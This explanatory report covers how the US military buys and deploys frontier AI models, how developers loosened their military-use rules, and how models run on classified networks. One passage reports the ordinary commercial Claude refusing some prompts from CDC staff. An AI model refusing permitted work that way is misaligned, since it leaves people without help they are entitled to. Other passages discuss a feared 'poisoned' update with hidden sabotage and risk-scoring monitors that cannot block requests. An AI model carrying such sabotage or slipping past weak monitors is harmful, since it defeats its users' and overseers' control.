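# Defense and intelligence procurement of frontier AI models since 2024

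## How the United States buys AI for secret work, and who is meant to check it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Their makers built them for offices, programmers and the general public, and at first avoided most military work. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google ruled out weapons and surveillance work until 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with all four companies. By 2026 frontier models were running on military networks that carry secret information.

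Congress, the courts and the press normally check what the American armed forces buy, but they need facts to do it, and facts are scarce when the work is secret. The government classifies some of them, but even an unclassified contract can be unavailable because the supplier treats its terms as a trade secret or because nobody at the Pentagon chooses to release it.

### Who buys

No single office buys AI for the US government. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a Pentagon office set up to spread the use of data and AI, made the July 2025 awards under its own contracting authority, as it stated in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). CDAO also provides models to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as cyber. The commands get some of this access through an Army workspace for language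 models and some through software they already have, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for military intelligence and targeting. A targeting staff can therefore use a frontier model even if its command has no contract with the developer.

Individual commands also buy AI for themselves. US Cyber Command made a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, gives little detail beyond the purpose, "AI platform training". The armed services have much larger deals of their own. The Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The intelligence agencies rent separate cloud computing for their more highly classified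 work, and Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. Developers also supply models through other companies. Anthropic has supplied the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, so a total of the developers' own contracts with the Pentagon would leave out part of the trade.

### Other transaction agreements

Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of standard terms, and a 1984 competition law. Unless a statute makes an exception, that law requires "full and open competition", in which every responsible supplier may bid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*.

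CDAO instead used other transaction agreements for the frontier developers. These are binding deals that fall outside both the rulebook and the competition law. Congress first allowed them in 1989 for the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, writes in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper".

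The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the statute for prototype agreements, requires competitive procedures only "to the maximum extent practicable". A company that won a prototype agreement through competition and completed the prototype may then receive the production work without another competition, so a competition for a small experimental project can determine who gets the large order.

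The process is also less public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that officials may choose from white papers or oral pitches without issuing a formal request for proposals. Losing bidders can challenge an ordinary award before GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, but here their options are narrower and more confusing. GAO declines most such cases. The court accepted one in February 2025, brought by the arms maker Raytheon, and the law firm Pillsbury reads the ruling as making the court the usual forum when an agency is actually buying something. Protests matter to outsiders because they force an agency to defend its choice to someone outside the agency.

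An agreement that pays more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records. This requirement does not apply to a company that made no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year. The exemption could easily cover an AI developer on its first government job. The contracting office may also waive the requirement if it first tells Congress why. GAO's right to examine the records ends three years after the final payment.

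Whether the Pentagon must notify Congress of an agreement depends on its size. Under the U.S. Code, a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million needs a written finding by the head of the contracting office. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees 30 days in advance only if the expected cost is above $500 million. PolicyRisk's online copy of the statute, *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, showed the same thresholds in September 2026. The July 2025 agreements had ceilings of $200 million each, or $800 million together, but the law counts each agreement separately, so none required advance notice. For production, officials must notify Congress starting at $100 million, and they may do so when they make the award.

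Toh and Ayoub object that these agreements also exempt contractors from certifying cost and pricing data, a requirement that protects the government from overcharging. That is true, but it matters less for AI developers than for a maker of helicopter parts, because federal law already exempts "nontraditional" contractors from certification. The category is broad enough that GAO includes Microsoft in it in its list of recipients.

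The Pentagon argues that these agreements are faster and attract companies that would otherwise stay away. Space Force officials told GAO that using one cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months. Still, ten of the 18 weapons programs GAO examined planned to switch to ordinary contracts for production, partly because, officials said, those contracts give better insight into contractors' costs. Use of the agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a default for software programs.

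Congress receives annual reports on these awards. When GAO checked the report for fiscal 2023, it found that only seven of the 48 awards listed as ordinary production contracts actually were. Officials said they had left a field off the form they sent out. The Pentagon misreported the awards because it did not know what it had bought, not because it was hiding anything.

### What "up to $200 million" means

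OpenAI's agreement is a good example because its public record is unusually complete. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists it as a prototype agreement valued at $200 million, with completion estimated for July 2026. The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement. On the day of the award, CDAO obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998, about one percent of the ceiling.

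Nine months later, total obligations were still about $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last updated on 31 March 2026. An amendment had raised the potential value by one dollar and moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. "Up to $200 million over two years" therefore accurately describes the agreement, even though the government had obligated only about $2 million.

The database also lists the potential value as $1,999,999, a hundredth of what the Pentagon announced, presumably because officials entered only the funded part. It places the work in Las Vegas, while the Pentagon described most of it as being in the Washington area. It marks the award as competed but doesn't give the number of bidders. It also cannot show what other offices pay, such as Cyber Command's separate $3.5 million, which is more than the total recorded for the $200 million agreement.

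Officials change an agreement through numbered modifications, which can add money, time or new work. New work is the hardest for outsiders to track. Later versions of the 2025 agreements, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, list additional deliverables, but the government blacked out what they are. One OpenAI document dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military units, but the spending record of 31 March shows no corresponding funds. The Pentagon may have paid under another agreement, may not have paid yet, or may not have updated its data. The public record does not show which.

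### Classified networks and national security systems

American officials classify information as confidential if its release could damage national security, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. They also place some programs in compartments, which people need more than a top secret clearance to access. For commercial cloud services, the Pentagon uses a parallel scale of Impact Levels. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. The Pentagon's 2026 announcements add an Impact Level 7, also for classified work. These security ratings determine which data a service may hold, but they don't define what soldiers may do with the model.

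A broader legal category, the national security system, matters more for oversight. Federal law puts a computer system in this category if it handles classified information, serves intelligence, codes and code-breaking, the command of forces or a weapon, or is otherwise critical to a military or intelligence mission. Payroll and similar office software are excluded, but an entirely unclassified system can still qualify.

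The ordinary disclosure rules do not apply to systems with that label. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses under White House budget office rules, but national security systems fall under a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. Faiza Patel, also of the Brennan Center, points out in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025) that the memorandum requires an inventory of "high-impact" uses but makes no provision for publishing it. Toh and Ayoub add that agencies need not give the inventory to Congress either. An agency's chief AI officer may waive the accompanying risk rules for a year if the rules would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and may renew the waiver any number of times. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

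### Where a limit on use can sit

A developer that wants to keep its model out of domestic surveillance can write that limit into its usage policy, the published rules for all customers. The company can change the policy overnight without anyone else's agreement. Readers also cannot tell whether it binds the Pentagon, because a contract may override it. The Pentagon wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that Toh and Ayoub quote.

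A limit in the contract is firmer, because neither side can change it alone, but outsiders see it only if somebody releases the text. Its effect also depends on the wording. OpenAI's 2026 terms, as reproduced in the blog essay *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, allow use "for all lawful purposes" but rule out independent control of autonomous weapons in cases that law or regulation defines. Such a clause adds little where the law is permissive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and it does not prohibit the weapons.

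The developer can also train the model to refuse prohibited requests. A refusal takes effect immediately, without anyone having to detect a breach first. But the model has little information beyond the request, and a request to summarize phone records looks the same whether or not there is a warrant. The developer can also retrain the model not to refuse a government customer, and only the users would notice. Two documents that The Intercept received indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep refusals to a minimum. The Pentagon and OpenAI both replied that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

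### What Congress, the courts and the public may see

Members of Congress need no security clearance, though their staff do. The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees receive classified briefings and budget documents, but only a handful of leaders are briefed on the most closely held programs. The law requires unclassified annual reports on other transaction agreements but allows a classified annex. Classification therefore seldom keeps information from the right committee. The more common obstacles are that the committee doesn't know what to ask for or the executive branch doesn't answer.

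Judges may also read classified evidence in private, but only after someone with standing to sue has brought a case, and the government may invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves certain kinds of spying, is designed to work in secret. But Congress requires the executive branch to review the court's important opinions for release, and Patel credits the released opinions, though redacted, with much of what the public knows about how surveillance programs operate.

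The public has the daily award lists, procurement databases, company statements, leaks, and records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone can request government records under the act, but it exempts properly classified material and confidential commercial information. Proposals and business plans that companies submit in confidence for other transaction agreements have extra protection from disclosure for five years. The Intercept had to sue for its 400-odd pages, and many were heavily redacted.

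### Deeks's argument, and a reply to it

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who served as a White House lawyer under Biden, has given the best-known account of why AI strains these arrangements. Deeks (2025) argues in *The Double Black Box* that national security decisions are already a black box to the public, and that AI puts a second black box inside the first because even the people who use it find its workings hard to understand.

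Deeks argues that when a program is secret, citizens rely on legislators, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general to check it for them, because these officials can see the files and demand reasons. They do this by tracing how officials reached a decision. According to Patel's summary of the book, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, or whether analysts used AI to write a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework law that restricts high-risk uses, requires reports modeled on those for covert action, and sets up a joint committee on AI. Patel doubts that the covert-action model fits, because covert actions are separate events that an agency can report one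 by one, whereas an AI system in a command post may run day and night.

The strongest reply is that the public does not need to see the secret work at all, as long as independent people with clearances can. Deeks accepts part of this and suggests an expert board modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog inside the executive branch with access to secrets. Patel calls this type of oversight "critical". The surveillance court's released opinions support the argument by showing that insiders can enforce rules and later account for how they did so.

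But the reply is a weak description of the oversight that existed by 2026. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the privacy board, which left it without a quorum. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons. A security clearance also doesn't give someone the means to check the technology itself. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon unit that works with Silicon Valley, reviewed how its AI suppliers were following its ethical guidelines. It found that some left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

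Deeks's argument applies most strongly to questions about performance, such as why a system picked the wrong target. Much of what outsiders want to know about the purchase of frontier models is administrative, such as what the contract permits, what the Pentagon paid and which command uses the model. A clerk with the file could answer these questions, so the opacity of the technology does not explain any missing answers.

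### Three reasons for secrecy

Classification is the first reason people think of for keeping information secret. It means an official has judged that releasing the material would harm national security, and anyone who discloses it may go to prison.

Commercial confidentiality protects a supplier's prices, its methods, and sometimes the terms it was willing to accept. It can keep facts from the Pentagon as well as from the public, as the Defense Innovation Unit discovered. FOIA requires agencies to mark the exemption they rely on for each deletion, so a reader can often tell whether a passage was withheld for commercial confidentiality or military secrecy. But the government cited both for the new deliverables in the 2025 agreements, so declassifying those lines would not have been enough to release them.

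Sometimes no law forbids disclosure, and officials or companies are simply unwilling to disclose. Unwillingness leaves no mark on a document and is the hardest of the three to prove. The best sign of it is a refusal to answer a question that was once answered freely. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review set out in its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it was asked whether that was still true. The question was not about any individual system, but the Pentagon replied, according to Toh and Ayoub, that it could not comment on "individual weapons systems".

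## How AI companies changed their rules on military use, 2024 to 2025

Four developers loosened their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI and Google deleted rules that had applied to everyone, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs but exempted selected government customers. Usage policies are the easiest limits on military use for outsiders to read, and anyone who keeps the old versions can see what a company deleted and when. With an exemption, the rule that applies to the customer is in a contract, and the public policy can stay the same or even become stricter.

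### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The revised policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. On 12 January, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the two versions.

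The new weapons clause was slightly broader than the old one, since it covered using weapons as well as developing them. But the old policy, read literally, had also kept armies from using ChatGPT even for procurement paperwork. After the rewrite, an army could use the model for anything short of harming people or developing or using weapons. OpenAI did not define what counted as harming people, so it was unclear whether an army could use the model to summarize intelligence for an air campaign. When The Intercept asked whether the harm rule covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say. Felix said only that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

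OpenAI did not announce the change. It wrote in its changelog that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. Hardly anyone noticed before The Intercept's article, as Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

Felix at first defended the rewrite in the same terms, as a set of universal principles that people could easily remember. A later email added that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and that the update would provide "the ability to have these discussions". This is hard to reconcile with the changelog, because a clarification would not have allowed discussions that the old rule prevented. *OpenAI removes ban on military use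 of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) quotes a company statement that lists communications surveillance among the uses still forbidden. The statement also describes the DARPA work as already under way, so OpenAI's practice had probably stopped matching the old ban before the ban was removed.

By autumn 2024, OpenAI was seeking military customers, whom it had once excluded, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*. In late October, after President Biden signed the national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI explained how it chose such work. Its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use, and it would keep its bans on harming people, destroying property and developing weapons.

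The review then became part of the public rules. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025 prohibits use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The clause gives no criteria for approval. OpenAI had restored a restriction on national security customers, which it could lift privately for any one of them. In less than two years, OpenAI had dropped its ban and then adopted something close to Anthropic's system of exceptions.

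### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from 15 September 2023, banned everyone from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" and banned businesses from using it for "battlefield management applications". The policy allowed US police forces to use Claude for office work and for finding missing persons, but it had no comparable exception for the military or intelligence agencies.

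The next relevant version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June 2024. It extended the ban on battlefield management from businesses to all users. It also dropped the verb "utilize" from the weapons rule, which now covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. The omission may have been accidental, since Anthropic continued to say that its policy also restricted the "use" of weapons.

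A more important change was a new paragraph near the top that allowed Anthropic to agree on separate limits with some government customers, based on what each one does and is legally allowed to do. The only condition was that Anthropic judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage rules that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Restrictions on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model could be.

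The announcement was much more open than OpenAI's changelog, but it did not name the agencies or reproduce any contract. The clause is also much broader than the examples. It does not limit exceptions to intelligence analysis, so Anthropic could agree to other uses without changing the public text. By February 2026, the military and other security agencies were using Claude for modeling and simulation as well as intelligence work, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Readers could not tell from the usage policy alone which of these uses needed an exception or who had one.

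Anthropic conceded less on surveillance. Its *Usage Policy update* (2025), which took effect that September, reworded the rules for law enforcement but kept the surveillance limits. OpenAI's policy at that time restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out that this phrase may allow any monitoring the law authorizes. The difference matters a lot in government work because an intelligence agency can nearly always cite some legal authority for what it does.

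### Meta and Google

Meta's case differs because anyone could download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for free and run them on their own computers. The license barred military, warfare and espionage uses, but on 4 November 2024 Meta announced that US agencies working on defense and national security, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. The ban stayed in the license for everyone else.

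Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta correctly called that use unauthorized, but this had no practical effect. A company can cut off a customer when it runs the model on its own servers, but Meta could not cut off someone who had already downloaded the weights. Its exception therefore gave American agencies legal permission for a use it could not technically prevent.

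Meta's stated reason was national advantage. In *Our Open Source Approach* (2025), it called open models essential to America's position in innovation, economic growth and national security, and described the race to build AI as fiercely competitive. The risk framework it set out there focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and does not prioritize ordinary military use by the United States as a danger.

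Google had made a promise about its own conduct rather than a rule for customers. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage that later led to today's Maven Smart System. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included surveillance that violated international norms, as well as weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026).

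On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with general commitments to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. None of these rules out a particular product, as the old pledges had. Google announced the update in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The post did not mention that the pledges on weapons and surveillance had been removed, and readers learned this from reporters who compared the old and new pages.

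### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers in 2022 about the risks of military use, told The Intercept in 2024 that OpenAI's old policy had plainly ruled out military work, while the new one replaced safety with flexibility and legal compliance. Much weapons development is lawful, so a policy based on legal compliance permits much of it. Khlaaf also warned that the models' bias and errors would make military operations imprecise and kill civilians. Models have become far more accurate since then, which weakens that warning somewhat. The objection to relying on the law does not depend on accuracy, and the Pentagon later used the same legal standard in negotiations, demanding that developers accept any lawful use.

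Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, objected to OpenAI's distinction between weapons and other military uses. Suchman thought it would be disingenuous for a company to supply the command and control systems that weapons depend on and claim to have no part in weapons. The objection also applies, though less strongly, to Anthropic's exceptions, because a warning of an attack can help a bomber crew as well as a diplomat, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned only the diplomatic use.

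Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, asked how OpenAI meant to enforce such vague language. Enforcement was already in doubt under the old rule. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban on "military and warfare", and by January 2024 custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

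In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations, TIME reported that August. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and some staff questioned it on internal forums, according to The Washington Post. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive. Neither protest won a written rule like the one Google's staff had won in 2018, and Google deleted its pledges nine months after the DeepMind letter.

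The companies mostly answered their critics by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* reports that OpenAI made this argument in October 2024, on the grounds that AI can either strengthen or undermine democratic values. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. This is a reasonable case for letting some democratic government have the technology, but it does not settle which uses a company should allow. Anthropic kept a ban on weapons work while Google dropped its own, though both gave nearly the same reason.

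Companies also argue that they can do more good by working with governments than by refusing to. In its 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI concedes that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power", and offers to help oversight bodies build the technical understanding they need. Under the July 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at AI Now, told The Intercept that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest. Advising the Pentagon, which is their customer, also gives the companies influence over its purchases, which is very different from helping anyone check them.

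### Why the rules changed

Reporters first attributed the changes to money. Within days of OpenAI's change, Palazzolo noted that the company's narrower wording could open up a lucrative defense market. But early receipts were tiny, about one percent of the contract's ceiling in OpenAI's case. If the companies changed their rules for money, they did so for revenue they expected later, or because a Pentagon contract would improve their standing with other cautious buyers.

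The second Trump administration cannot have started the trend, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their rules while Joe Biden was president, Meta on the day before the 2024 election. Biden also urged agencies to adopt AI in a memorandum. Only Google acted after Donald Trump returned to office, about two weeks after his inauguration, and the new administration may have affected its timing.

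Demand from particular government customers fits the dates better. OpenAI already had a project with DARPA when it rewrote its policy. Anthropic announced its exceptions in the same post in which it announced that two Claude models were available in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence agencies.

Beliefs about national security are harder to test as a motive, because a company that only wanted the sales would profess them too. They do help explain why Anthropic kept some restrictions. A firm interested only in revenue had little reason to keep rules that its largest potential customer disliked, yet Anthropic later lost Pentagon business rather than give up its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is less public evidence that such beliefs influenced OpenAI and Google. Customer demand and expected sales explain most of what those two companies did, whatever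 their executives believed.

### The policies in late 2026

Google has not restored its old pledges. Meta's license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still banned military use, and the company's government exception remained in place.

OpenAI now sets out its limits in several documents. Its usage policy contains the approval rule. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, calls for democratic accountability and meaningful human judgment in sensitive uses. *Our agreement with the Department of War* announces limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

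Anthropic's public rules on weapons are stricter than they were in 2023. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic described the latest revision as mostly a clarification and cited misuse in weapons development and surveillance that it had seen over the past year. The *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, bars users from developing or testing weapons, developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones. The rule again covers using weapons as well as making them. The ban on battlefield management remains, and the surveillance rule that contains it now also covers tracking people through data already collected.

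The new text is looser in one respect, because it bars only illegal sales and transfers of weapons, whereas the 2024 policy barred marketing or distributing them at all. Anthropic also states that the policy does not exclude any industry as such, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll. The paragraph that lets Anthropic write different rules for government customers is word for word the same as in June 2024.

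## Versions of the models made for government and classified networks

A developer's ability to enforce its rules depends on where the model runs. Requests to the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude usually go over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. On a classified network, a contractor or the government runs the model on computers that the developer may be unable to reach. Developers have also trained some of these models to refuse less than the public versions do.

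The fullest public account is of Claude, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 and had to explain in court how the military runs its models. Most of the detail comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems. But the government did not rebut the technical evidence and relied on part of it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

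### How a model gets onto a classified network

Few companies have data centers that the Pentagon has approved for secret data, so a developer usually needs a host. The host may be a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, or an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' products into a larger system. At Impact Level 6, the Defense Information Systems Agency grants the approval and lists each service it covers, as Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* shows. The developer also needs its own clearance to support classified projects, and Anthropic's top secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. The developer has full control of the model until handing it over, and can retrain it, add limits or decline to supply it.

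The weights must then get onto a network that may be air-gapped, meaning it has no internet connection. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the process for Google's own platform software. Someone downloads the files on a connected computer, copies them to an external hard drive or thumb drive, and uploads them on the other side. Staff there compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file has changed. Model weights presumably travel in much the same way. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but it cannot reveal a fault that was there when the developer packed it. After the transfer, the developer can no longer see what happens to that copy.

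The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behavior with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. It sees only the feedback the Pentagon sends and can change the model in response. The tests are separate from the security authorization, and a secure platform can still host a model that gives bad answers.

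Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model is static, partly to protect secrets, so users' questions do not change it. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told Bloomberg in 2024 that a model for spies should not learn from their questions and then reveal them (Quartz, 2024). If it did, an analyst could learn about a program they had no clearance for.

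Anthropic left a monitoring program in Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. The program gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores may be the best record of whether someone has used Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms. An inspector general or a congressional committee could ask the Pentagon for them.

Updates give the developer some influence again because it decides what goes into the next version, though the customer decides whether and when to install it. Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, since it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then repeat their tests. On Google's air-gapped appliance, the customer's staff transfer the new files to an upgrade machine, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*.

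By the summer of 2026, the government's remaining technical worry about Anthropic was that, as government lawyers argued, the company might supply a "poisoned" replacement model containing hidden sabotage. Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it. The district court accepted that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The worry is technically reasonable, but it applies equally to the companies that have been replacing Anthropic.

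Developers also provide staff with security clearances. OpenAI promised the Pentagon engineers and safety researchers, and xAI offers engineers. These staff can learn things about a model's use that no automatic report would send to headquarters. But they see only what the customer shows them, and they are not allowed to pass classified details to colleagues who lack clearance. An engineer could therefore know about a breach of the company's terms and be unable to report it to the people who wrote them.

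### Who runs the safeguards

A developer has far more control over a model it serves from its own cloud. It can run classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag prohibited requests. It can also stop an answer, suspend an account or replace the model for everyone overnight. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

OpenAI says it kept much of this control in its February 2026 agreement for classified networks. It describes the arrangement as "cloud-only" and says it runs the safeguards itself and can update the classifiers. It also promised not to supply models with their guardrails off, or to install any models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). It said that other laboratories, by contrast, had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

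The accusation is partly true of Claude Gov. The court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the military was "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow human values, and some of that protection carries over to Claude Gov.

A cloud deployment, as OpenAI describes its own, does not by itself let a company see how the military uses its model. Claude also ran in a cloud, on Amazon's servers, and Anthropic could not see what the military did with it. OpenAI's control depends on who operates the safeguards and who reads the alerts. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of its employees would see an alert from a classified network, or whether they could block a request without the Pentagon's consent. If cleared OpenAI staff can do both, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had, but the difference is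 small if they can only update a classifier whose results stay with the Pentagon.

### From Microsoft's GPT-4 to Claude Gov

Microsoft announced the first of these systems in May 2024. It had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network where US intelligence agencies could analyze top secret information. A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg reporter Manson (2024) that no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. According to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*, the work took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft must therefore have started around November 2022, more than a year before OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses, though the ban may not have covered intelligence analysis.

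On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, software for applying models to an organization's own data. Amazon supplied the cloud and SageMaker, its service for running models, and Palantir supplied an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. The companies mentioned no changes to the models. The only performance figure they gave came from an American insurer, which had used 78 AI agents to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. This is weak evidence about intelligence work, where mistakes are harder to notice and can do far more harm.

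This arrangement also put a company between Anthropic and the soldiers using Claude. The platform partners were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If a military unit broke the policy, Anthropic would probably have to complain first to a partner such as Palantir, which has a lot of Pentagon business to protect.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. The public learned of it three months later, when Anthropic announced that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

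Anthropic said that Claude Gov refused less when dealing with classified material, understood intelligence and defense documents better, was more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpreted cybersecurity data better. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described the change in refusals more broadly, stating that Claude Gov was "less prone to refuse" requests that the company would prohibit in a civilian setting, such as those involving classified documents, military operations, or threat analysis.

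The private usage rules had changed as well. When Anthropic first announced exceptions for selected agencies, it said its restrictions on malicious cyber operations would still apply to them. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the court. Anthropic may not regard a lawful military hack as "malicious", but the permission became public only through the lawsuit.

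There is a practical case for models that refuse less, because a rule that makes sense for anonymous members of the public can get in the way of experts doing their jobs. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

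### What OpenAI, xAI and Google offered

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for unclassified work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency could install it in its own part of Microsoft's cloud, which would make it easier to meet requirements such as Impact Level 5. GovCIO Media & Research quoted an OpenAI sales manager as saying that customers received "the software itself" and could therefore authorize it faster. But the software relied on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, so an agency could host its own ChatGPT without holding the model's weights. The model was GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and the ordinary usage policies applied. OpenAI did not announce any reduction in refusals. It was still evaluating whether to offer the product in Microsoft's classified cloud.

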